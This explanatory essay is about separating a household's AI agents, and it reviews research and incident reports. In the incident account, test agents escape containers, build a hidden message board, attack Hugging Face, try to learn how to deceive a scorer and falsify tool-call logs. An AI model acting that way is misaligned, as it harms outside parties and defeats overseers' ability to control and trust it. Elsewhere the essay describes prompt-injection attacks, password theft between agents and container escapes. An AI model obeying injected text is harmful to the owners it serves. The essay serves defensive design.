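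OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports a single owner, or a team whose members trust one another, on each Gateway, and tells people who don't trust one another to use separate Gateways. OpenClaw doesn't promise to keep one owner's agents apart from each other in the way the household wants. The reason given for separate Gateways is close to the definition of reach, because everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. The developers had people in mind, but a web worker that has read a stranger's page can also pass on what the stranger wants. To separate its agents firmly, the household would need several Gateways, preferably on separate computers, and someone would again have to carry the bills across by hand.

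### Is a human coordinator any different?

A person who reads the mail worker's report and enters a payment also connects the compartments, and has at least as much reach as an orchestrator. If reach were all that mattered, replacing the orchestrator with a person would gain nothing. People also fall for false invoices, and Christodorescu and colleagues mark human weakness as a factor in two of their eleven attacks on agents.

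An attack is less likely to get past the owner, who knows things that are in none of the messages, such as which company supplies the water and what the last bill came to. The owner can also ring the company on a number from an old letter. A household with five bills a month pays only sixty a year, so an attacker who sent twenty versions of the same false notice would soon arouse suspicion. A person who copies only the payee and the amount also leaves behind any instructions hidden elsewhere in the report.

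Most of this advantage disappears if the person only approves the orchestrator's plans. A request to pay 84 euros to the water company's new account repeats the attacker's false information but leaves out the suspicious web address. Claude Code's users grew careless about approval requests, and Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests also lead people to grant broad, lasting approvals just to stop the questions. They would allow low-risk reading with narrow tokens and save human approval for payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and permission changes. Five payments a month are few enough to check, as long as the owner compares each one with the original bill.

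### Guarding the orchestrator

An owner might reasonably prefer guarding one orchestrator well to guarding several agents that talk to each other freely. All the messages pass through one place, where the owner can use the strongest model, keep a complete log and check every plan. Surapani and colleagues compare six places for such a check. A check beside the orchestrator has access to the task, the steps so far and the calls to other agents, so it could detect an attempted payment when the user had asked for a summary. A check at the bank or the mail provider can usually tell only who holds the credential.

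A good guard could make a large difference. If it stopped nine attempts in ten in the first illustrative case, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 10% to 1% per attempt, and the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would fall from 88% to about 18%. But if the guard fails, the attacker may gain the use of all four compartments, whereas hijacking only the web worker would expose none of the household's data. Surapani and colleagues would use the model's own training as a first filter and let fixed checks outside the model make the final decision. Such checks can enforce a spending limit or a list of payees, but they can't verify that the water company has changed banks.

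Separation still helps somewhat when an orchestrator directs the containers. In the illustrative figures, dividing the work halves the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Over twenty attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from 99% to 88% for a weak model, which makes little difference. For a strong model it falls from 18% to 10%, which is a useful reduction, and narrower tasks or stricter workers would lower it further.

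Compartments help most against hostile programs. A malicious package that takes over a single sandbox with every login can take everything at once. If it takes over only the code worker's machine, it can't read the mailbox or copy the bank credential, even though the same orchestrator directs all three workers. It has to get the orchestrator and another worker to act on a false report. This is easier for the package than for a malicious web page, because a program that controls the machine can write the whole report itself, without first having to manipulate the worker's model.

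## What happens when researchers attack agents that are directed by another agent?

Researchers have repeatedly made one agent run a harmful program by having another agent read a hostile web page. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source kits for building teams of agents. A typical AutoGen team had separate agents for reading files, browsing the web, writing code and running it. In two of the AutoGen versions, an orchestrator chose which agent acted next, and in another the agents took turns in a fixed order.

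In the main test, a user asked the team to look at a web page, unaware that an attacker controlled it. The attack counted as successful if the team tried to run a program that would have given the attacker control of the computer. The researchers had altered the agent that runs code to record the attempt and stop. They ran each variant of the test ten times. For comparison, they tried three older prompt injections on most of the teams.

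| Team | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not tested |
| AutoGen, fixed turns | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

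The paper reports average success rates across models of 45 to 64%, depending on the team. A simple average of the rates above is higher for AutoGen, at 67 to 77%, so the paper probably weights the runs differently. Some teams completed the attacker's tasks almost as reliably as their legitimate ones. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Magentic-One team ran the harmful program slightly more often than it fetched a harmless page.

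The team with fixed turns did no better than the others, although no orchestrator decided who acted next. Its agents could still read part of one another's work, which let the attacker's text reach the agent that runs code.

A container would have protected the host in these tests, but not the data inside the container. CrewAI lets a team of agents consult stored information about its user, and in a further test the attacker tried to make the agents send that information out. This worked in 3 to 65% of runs, depending on the models and on whether the hostile text was in a web page or a local file. It worked more often when the orchestrator used GPT-4o than the weaker GPT-4o-mini, probably because a stronger model is better at completing multi-step tasks, including an attacker's.

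### How a team can fail when its agents refuse

The models did not follow every harmful instruction. The older injections almost never worked. When a user openly asked for the harmful program to be run, teams using GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never complied. Most of the open requests that succeeded were made to teams using Gemini models.

Triedman and colleagues explain the difference by separating the content that agents handle from their reports on how the work is going. An orchestrator has to act on those reports, since a team is useful largely because it can try something else when a step fails. In the successful attacks, the hostile text influenced one of these reports. The orchestrator received that report from its own worker and, acting as a confused deputy, turned it into an ordinary task for the agent that runs code.

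One agent's refusal also did not stop the others from going ahead. In one AutoGen run, the agent that writes code refused to produce a harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a warning not to run it, and another agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that a program was malicious and noted this in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the program. An owner who tested only the coding agent would have seen the refusal or the warning and might have concluded that the team was safe.

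The experiment does not show whether dividing the work among agents made the system easier to attack. The researchers tested the older injections and the open requests on whole teams, and they did not try the new attack on a single agent with all the same tools, which might have failed just as often. The models date from 2024, and both companies have replaced them several times since.

### One agent and a team under the same attack

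*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on newer models. This controlled comparison gave the same task, tools, browser and model either to one agent or to a team built with CrewAI. The team divided access much as the household does. Only one agent could read the user's saved passwords, only one could handle files, and others did jobs such as shopping or research. Any of these specialists could ask another for help.

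The attacker controlled only web content. One attack aimed to steal a saved password, and another the session data that keeps a user logged in to a shop. Each percentage below combines 36 runs, a third of them with extra safety instructions and a third with a setting that made agents write a plan before acting.

| Model | Password, one agent | Password, team | Session data, one agent | Session data, team |
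|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Giving the passwords to a separate agent provided almost no protection, because that agent supplied them when another agent asked. With GPT-5.4, it made leaks much more common. Under ordinary instructions, the single agent leaked the password in none of 12 runs, while the team leaked it in 11. Malla and Siby attribute such differences to context that gets lost between agents. A single agent can compare the site it is visiting with the site the password belongs to, but an agent that receives only another agent's request has less reason to make that comparison.

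The result for GPT-5.2 and session data shows that a team can also be safer, but this was because its agents made mistakes. Malla and Siby read the records of failed attacks on the GPT teams and found that in 22 of 26, an agent had wrongly concluded that the team lacked a tool for the next step, a mistake that would also stop a legitimate task. In other runs, an agent summarised a page without reading its text, and so never passed on the attacker's instructions.

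Extra safety instructions helped single agents more than teams. They reduced theft of session data to zero with three of the four models for the single agent, but only with Sonnet 4.6 for the team. Writing a plan first did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.4 it raised the single agent's rate of password theft from zero to a third.

Malla and Siby also tested an attack that requires two agents, which hand a job back and forth until the system crashes. Under ordinary instructions, the attack worked in 58 to 100% of runs with three of the models. It never worked with Sonnet 4.6, which usually warned the user before reaching the decisive page.

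The differences are large for such small samples, but they come from one kit and a few chosen attacks. The specialists could also contact one another directly, so the results may not carry over exactly to a household where every message goes through an orchestrator. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. *LivePI* (2026), a test of single agents, found a similar spread between models. Attacks through local documents never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 but succeeded half the time against GLM-5.

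*OMNI-LEAK* (2026) shows that an attack can also pass through a central orchestrator. In its experiment, the attacker could write only to the public part of a database. An agent that searched the database read the planted text and influenced the orchestrator, which then told a mail agent to send private records to the attacker. The access controls worked as designed, and they let the agents retrieve the records because the request came from a user who was entitled to see them.

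### From a success rate to a household's risk

All these percentages apply only once an agent has encountered an attack, which may seldom happen in everyday use. In the password test, all 288 runs reached the attacker's page because the user's own task led the agent there. To estimate the risk in ordinary use, a household would also need to know how often its agents encounter attacks that could work on their software.

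Suppose the web agent opens 200 pages a day, or 73,000 a year, and attacks succeed 69% of the time when the agent encounters one. If one page in 100,000 carries such an attack, the household can expect about one successful attack every two years. At one page in ten million, that falls to about one every 200 years. The studies give no figure for this share, and it could change quickly if attackers decided household agents were worth targeting.

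The tests can also understate the danger, because researchers try a fixed set of attacks, whereas a determined attacker can keep adjusting one until it works. A single successful attack proves that the system is vulnerable, but it may still be vulnerable if every attack in the test fails.

### Memory, loops and misplaced checks

Trail of Bits, where Dinaburg works, built a series of small demonstrations to find out which features of a team of agents make it vulnerable. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, from July 2025, describes these teams, which were made with Google's Agent Development Kit. The basic team had an orchestrator, a web agent and an agent that runs code. When the web agent opened a hostile page, the code agent ended up running the attacker's program, as in the experiment by Triedman and colleagues. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show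 what can go wrong but not how often.

The code agent in the basic team had far more power than the web agent but accepted the web agent's output without checking it. Trail of Bits suggests recording where each piece of information came from and having ordinary software, not a model, block combinations that should never occur. In the household, such a rule could prevent web page content from setting the payee of a bill.

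Memory let an attack persist after the visit to the page that caused it, as it had in ChatGPT's Mac app. When the web agent could save its user's preferences, one hostile page changed how the agent later treated an unrelated page. In another demonstration, the web agent read medical records between visiting the hostile page and the unrelated one, and the code agent then sent the records out. A safer memory would accept only values from a fixed list, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit for a weather agent.

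Loops between agents also gave an attacker more opportunities. The code agent could create web pages, and the web agent could read them and send new work to the code agent, so the result of one attack could start the next. The crash that Malla and Siby caused a year later also relied on agents that could hand work back to each other.

In the last demonstration, the team's security check covered only material from the web. It did not cover the attacker's text, which arrived in an address that the user had supplied. Trail of Bits concludes that checks should apply to every message between agents and not depend on any one agent's cooperation.

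The company also warned that attacks succeed more often against more capable models. The data theft results in the CrewAI test fit that warning. But the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, when run as single agents, resisted both thefts at least as well as older models from the same companies, and in some cases far better. Much of that improvement disappeared when the models worked in teams.

### Containers around AI penetration testers

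Most of these experiments concern messages between agents that have no strong barrier around them. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that do have one. The researchers studied 12 open-source AI systems for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer to find its weaknesses. They played an attacker who controls the computer under test and wants to break into the tester's own machine.

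Each system has a control program that runs the model, stores its keys and issues commands. The paper calls this program the orchestrator, but it is the software around the agent, much like OpenClaw's Gateway, not a separate agent. Nine systems could run the commands in a container, and the researchers turned the container on wherever it was optional. The other three ran the commands directly on the user's computer.

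The researchers rebuilt ten of the systems in a common test program and tried each with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In 176 of 180 runs (97.8%), the agent downloaded a program from the target and ran it, which gave the attacker control of the environment where the commands run. In the other four, the model declined to begin the penetration test. The researchers did not plant any instructions, a tactic they consider mostly ineffective against current models.

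This rate is close to a worst case, because a penetration tester has to work with hostile computers and run unfamiliar tools. An agent that sorts letters does neither. The household's code agent is more comparable to the penetration tester, because it installs packages that strangers wrote.

After that, the outcome depended little on the model. The attacker could reach the host in 10 of the 12 systems: all three without a container and seven of the nine with one. The attacker gained full control of the host in eight systems according to the paper's text, but nine according to its summary table. The attacker could also steal keys or other secrets from 11 of the 12.

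The paper describes six of the container escapes in detail, none of which required a kernel flaw. In three systems, the developers had given the container privileges that amounted to control of the host, sometimes because testing tools need unusual network access and sometimes for convenience. In two others, the container could contact a control service that required no login. One of these was AIRecon, whose control program ran on the host. A message from the hijacked container looked like one from the user, and the control program would run code on the host in response. In the remaining system, the container could change a settings file that the host later applied.

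Seven of the 12 systems had rules against dangerous commands or forbidden targets, and these rules failed in all seven. The control program checked the commands the model proposed, but an attacker inside the container could bypass these checks by running commands directly. A proxy outside the container would still have restricted the attacker's connections.

All four researchers work for Cracken, which sells AI security testing, so they have an interest in finding fault with free alternatives. But they list exact versions and escape routes, which makes their findings easy to check. They also report favourable results for two of the systems, having found no reliable way to reach the host from Artemis or STRIX, or to steal secrets from STRIX. Both used ordinary containers, so the failures elsewhere came mostly from what the developers had connected to the container.

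### Agents with their own machines and accounts

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement closer to Microsoft's advice. They ran six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine with its own storage, and had them set up their own email accounts. The agents could also write to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to mislead the agents. The researchers wanted to find out which failures could happen, and did not estimate how often they would.

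One outsider gained lasting influence over an agent called Ash through a document that Ash consulted. Ash then tried to persuade other agents to shut down, removed people from the chat server and sent emails without permission. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked. The paper does not report that any agent shut down. Ash's virtual machine kept it away from the other agents' files, but it could still influence those agents through its email and chat accounts.

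Some attempts to spread an attack failed. A researcher disguised hostile instructions in several ways and tried to have an agent broadcast them to other agents, but the agent refused each time.

In one case, communication between agents even improved their defences. A researcher made the same suspicious request to two agents, Doug and Mira. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future. Mira had already complied with the original request by then, and the paper does not test how well Mira kept to the new policy. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6, while Ash used Kimi K2.5, so the models may explain part of the difference between their behaviour and Ash's.

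Agents can also be wrongly reassured by agreeing with each other. In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the story, and each took the other's judgement as confirmation. But both had checked the story by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. They reached the right answer, but Mira's agreement added little to Doug's because both relied only on that account.

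## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about isolated agents that share a service?

The six agents in *Agents of Chaos* could write to one another because the researchers had let them set up email and chat accounts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in separate containers found a way to exchange messages, though nobody had given them one. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The investigators found no human attacker behind the agents, which had been looking for a way to cheat on a test.

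### The intended design

The test was ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called the flag. Every agent had its own container with no direct connection to the internet. Agents often need extra software, so the containers could download packages from a copy of Artifactory that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory fetched packages from public sites and stored them, so the containers never had to contact those sites. Many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

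This resembles a list of permitted destinations with a single entry. OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" when it announced the incident on 21 July. It had left out the filters that stop its public products from carrying out dangerous hacking, because they would have hidden how much the models could do.

### From a missing file to an attack on Hugging Face

The messages began during ordinary training, before the hacking test. OpenAI's technical report dates the first to 12 May, when an agent needed a protein database file that it could not get. The agent guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. The shared credential allowed them to write files, so they did not have to break in.

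By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using tips on this improvised message board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. An alert the next day led security staff to the test, and they worked out that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

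On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, and it failed. Staff investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover. They shut the service down, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control, and started a clean copy. This erased the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or what it meant. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

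Within about a day, agents had regained internet access through Artifactory and built a new board out of folder names. On 9 July, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their containers. One tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through Artifactory.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents had used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no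 evidence that they tampered with its public models or datasets.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity inside the company's network on 19 July and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

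### How one package service joined the containers

| Part of the design | Purpose | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| A container for each run | Keep an agent's programs away from the machine and from other runs | Agents broke out into the virtual machine around the container |
| A block on direct internet connections | Keep agents off the internet | It stopped a direct attempt on 9 July |
| Artifactory | Supply software without internet access | It carried messages between runs and requests to the internet |
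| A credential shared by many runs | Let agents install packages | OpenAI had removed it, and agents used requests that needed no login |

The agents did not also have to escape from their virtual machines, because they could already reach the package service. Each agent could leave text there for all the others to read. Connecting 1,200 agents to one service created about 1.4 million paths from one agent to another (1,200 × 1,199), none of which OpenAI had planned.

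The shared credential made the first board easy to build, but removing it did not prevent the second. METR found that agents could also communicate without creating a file or a folder. An agent asked Artifactory for a web page with an invented name, and Artifactory stored the name where other agents could see it. Lampson warned about this kind of indirect channel. Giving each run its own read-only credential would therefore have removed the easiest method but left others open. Giving each run a separate copy of the service, or using a fixed collection of packages that no run could add to, would have been more reliable.

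Several agents acted as orchestrators, though nobody had appointed them. One had a much larger budget than the agent that founded the board, and took over its notes. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work traceable to it. The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, with mixed success. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

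The agents also treated each other's messages as permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that reasoned that its instructions did not cover an attack on Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. For most of that week, the agents could not verify who had written a message, so an outsider with access to the message board could have posted the same word. A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which it tried to.

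METR believes that the group did things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with a lot of time. For example, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. Giving each agent its own package service would have stopped them from working together this way, but it would not have kept every agent off the internet, because a single agent could still have exploited the flaws in its own copy.

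### Training, absent safeguards and slow responses

Weak isolation made it possible for the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they did so partly because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

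Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI first reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions. METR, with more evidence, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The check they expected did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

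Training had made such behaviour more likely. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original broke into where it was stored, copied it and received a high reward. During one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and shared more data with one another without permission. OpenAI thinks they were extending habits learned in exercises where cooperation was allowed. Some of this training took place while the first message board and the route to the internet were open, so the model may have learned from the weak isolation of May and June to look for both in July.

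The test also lacked protections that OpenAI's customers get. In preliminary experiments after the incident, models were less than a hundredth as likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved that system with hindsight, so this result is weaker evidence that the system would catch a different kind of attack.

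Even without those protections, staff had enough information to prevent the attack. By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, at least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about it, so they repaired a compromised package service without addressing the agents' communication. Staff also responded slowly compared with the speed at which the agents worked. On 19 July, they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud services and took full control of a machine that ran Artifactory.

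That last intrusion also shows how a shared service can connect agents that run at different times. Agents using another unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator control. Starting each agent in a fresh container would not have removed the keys or code.

### OpenAI's changes

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked its research containers from making outside connections and from reaching Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. It also required the containers to run in microVMs, shut down the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

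In the longer-term design it published on 26 August, OpenAI assumes that any one part may fail. High-risk or untrusted model code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. Two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, limit where the code can connect. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that the code can still reach, and technical controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a controlled store of web pages that some jobs need.

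The changes to the network and supporting services address the route the agents used. Virtual machines are a stronger barrier than containers, but agents in virtual machines connected to the old Artifactory could have exchanged the same messages. The exception for stored web pages also deserves scrutiny, because agents had used an earlier service of this kind to reach Hugging Face in May.

When OpenAI trains or tests a model with tools, it now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, it expects staff to pause the training or test unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Much of this was still in progress in August. OpenAI was resuming some research under the new controls,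 but its largest planned training run with rewards remained on hold.

### How far to trust the investigation

The outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not read it all, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. METR reports that these agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR also could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

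OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of the safeguards or OpenAI's own response. The investigators could not query the main research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report discloses. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. It also acknowledges considering how its handling of the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

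Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they could see. They quote the Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly calling the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. METR itself had recently proposed a higher standard, in which outsiders would trace such behaviour to specific training runs, a process that could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

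These limits weaken some findings more than others. OpenAI first provided a selection of transcripts that covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and later a much fuller set. METR then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them, and probably identified which agents wrote six more. The figure of about 1,200 agents on the board is therefore fairly reliable. The figure of 700 attackers depends more on an AI model's judgement, and includes agents that only helped prepare the attack, for instance by searching for credentials. The agents' motives are less certain still. OpenAI's own tests are the only evidence of the effects of the missing safeguards.

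Agents that had broken out of their containers falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran, or a false result. METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique. An owner who relies on logs should still collect them where the agent cannot alter them, for example at a proxy outside the sandbox.

### What carries over to ordinary deployments

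An ordinary assistant is very unlikely to repeat the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked models to hack, switched off their filters, given some models impossible tasks and let many run for days. It also launched tens of thousands of agents, which made even rare behaviour likely to appear. If one agent in 10,000 would leave a note for the others, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents does so is about 86%, and the rest may then find the note. Among the household's four workers, the chance is about 0.04%.

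The message board is more relevant than the attack because it began with a missing file and a credential that worked as intended. The agents were doing ordinary training tasks, although they too lacked the safeguards of a finished product. An attacker could tell a hijacked agent where to leave a message, so the agent would not have to come up with the idea itself. The 0.04% chance therefore does not measure the risk to a household under attack.

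The household could easily create such a shared service by accident. Its code and web workers might download software through the same store on a home server, or its mail and bills workers might both edit the family calendar. If the mail worker copies a false invoice into the calendar, the bills worker can read it there even though their compartments have no direct link. The household would need to list every service that two compartments share and check whether one can leave anything there for the other to read. It would also need to check what each service can reach, because OpenAI's containers had no direct internet access but Artifactory did.

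## Can the separate agents be coordinated without giving the coordinator broad access?

Even after the household removes every accidental link between its compartments, it still has to get the details of each bill from the mail worker to the bills worker. It can avoid giving the coordinator broad access by keeping strangers' text away from the coordinator, by letting it issue only a fixed set of tasks, or by having the workers refuse some of its requests. The choice affects how much useful work the agents can still do.

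### A short program in place of the orchestrator

The simplest coordinator is an ordinary program with no language model in it. Bills suit this approach because the steps are the same every month:

1. Each evening, the program asks the mail worker for new invoices.
2. For each invoice, the worker returns a payee, an amount and a due date, and nothing else.
3. The program rejects the answer if the payee isn't on the household's list, the amount isn't a number or the date isn't a date.
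4. It looks up the payee's account number in a file that only a person can change.
5. It compares the amount with a fixed limit for that payee and checks that it hasn't already paid this month's bill.
6. If everything is in order, it gives the bills worker a payment order. Otherwise it asks the owner.

The false web page with the water company's "new" bank details no longer works, because account numbers from web pages or emails can't get into the file. A planted instruction to settle an overdue balance also fails, because a sentence would be rejected as an invalid amount.

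An attacker who hijacks the mail worker, or sends a convincing false invoice, can still choose the amount. If the limit for water is 100 euros and the real bill is 84, the household may pay 16 euros too much. The money goes to the real water company, so the attacker can't collect it and the household can ask for it back. The limit has to be a fixed figure, because if the program instead allowed 20% more than the previous payment, twelve false bills in a row could raise an 84-euro payment to about 749 euros. The attacker could also make the household pay late by having the mail worker leave out a bill, but a reminder about missing bills would catch this.

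The mail worker can't smuggle much data out through these values either. With five payees, amounts of up to 100 euros and 31 possible dates, each answer can carry about 21 bits, which is less than four characters of an access token. The attacker would also need some way to see the household's payments.

However, somebody has to write and maintain a program for each job. A genuine change of bank details has to wait until a person confirms it, and the program cannot handle a letter that is not a bill.

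### Placeholders for text the planner must not read

For requests in ordinary language, a model has to make the plan. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models so that the one making the plan never reads untrusted text. This privileged model takes the owner's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, moves data between them.

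Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the message, and the controller stores it under a placeholder name, such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and reports only that it is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the owner. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary.

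Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort a message into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can pass on the answer after checking that it is one of the permitted words. The household's program uses the same idea when it accepts only listed payees.

Willison called the pattern "pretty bad" in the same article, because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through can undo it. An attacker's text in a summary might also persuade the owner to paste private data into a website. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. If the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes, text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan is unchanged, but the document meant for Bob goes to the attacker.

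Their answer was CaMeL, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about a meeting:

1. The privileged model, which has seen only the request and the available tools, writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and attaches a label recording where it came from and who may read it.
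3. The quarantined model extracts an address. Because the address came from the email, it inherits the email's label.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the owner's rules. If the address is one the owner trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the owner.

Planted text can't add a step, because the privileged model finishes the plan before any software opens the email. The labels deal with false values. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email will let a hijacked agent send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can use the labels to refuse the message because of where its contents came from. CaMeL also helps privacy, because the provider of the privileged model receives only the owner's request. The quarantined model has an easier job, so a smaller model on the owner's computer might be able to do it.

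If the owner asks CaMeL to pay this week's water bill, its plan might be to find the invoice, extract the account number and the amount, and pay. A false invoice can supply a false account number, but the number stays labeled as coming from the email. A rule that allows payments only to accounts on the owner's list would block the payment. Without that rule, CaMeL would follow its plan and pay the attacker.

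Such rules are hard to write well. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the whole program before it runs. It ranks data by origin, with fixed text in the program as the most trusted, followed by the user's request, the output of outside tools and the quarantined model's answers. A value that depends on several others takes the lowest rank among them. One example rule forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount is untrusted. That would block payment of nearly every bill the household receives, since the amount normally comes from a letter. The household would have to accept an untrusted amount below a limit and be strict only about the payee.

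When a program would break a rule, the CaMeLoT checker produces an example of the violation, which the model can use to rewrite the program before any money is transferred. The checker assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

### CaMeL with several agents

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). That result was for single agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the protection does not hold when an orchestrator directs several workers, even if every agent, including the orchestrator, runs CaMeL.

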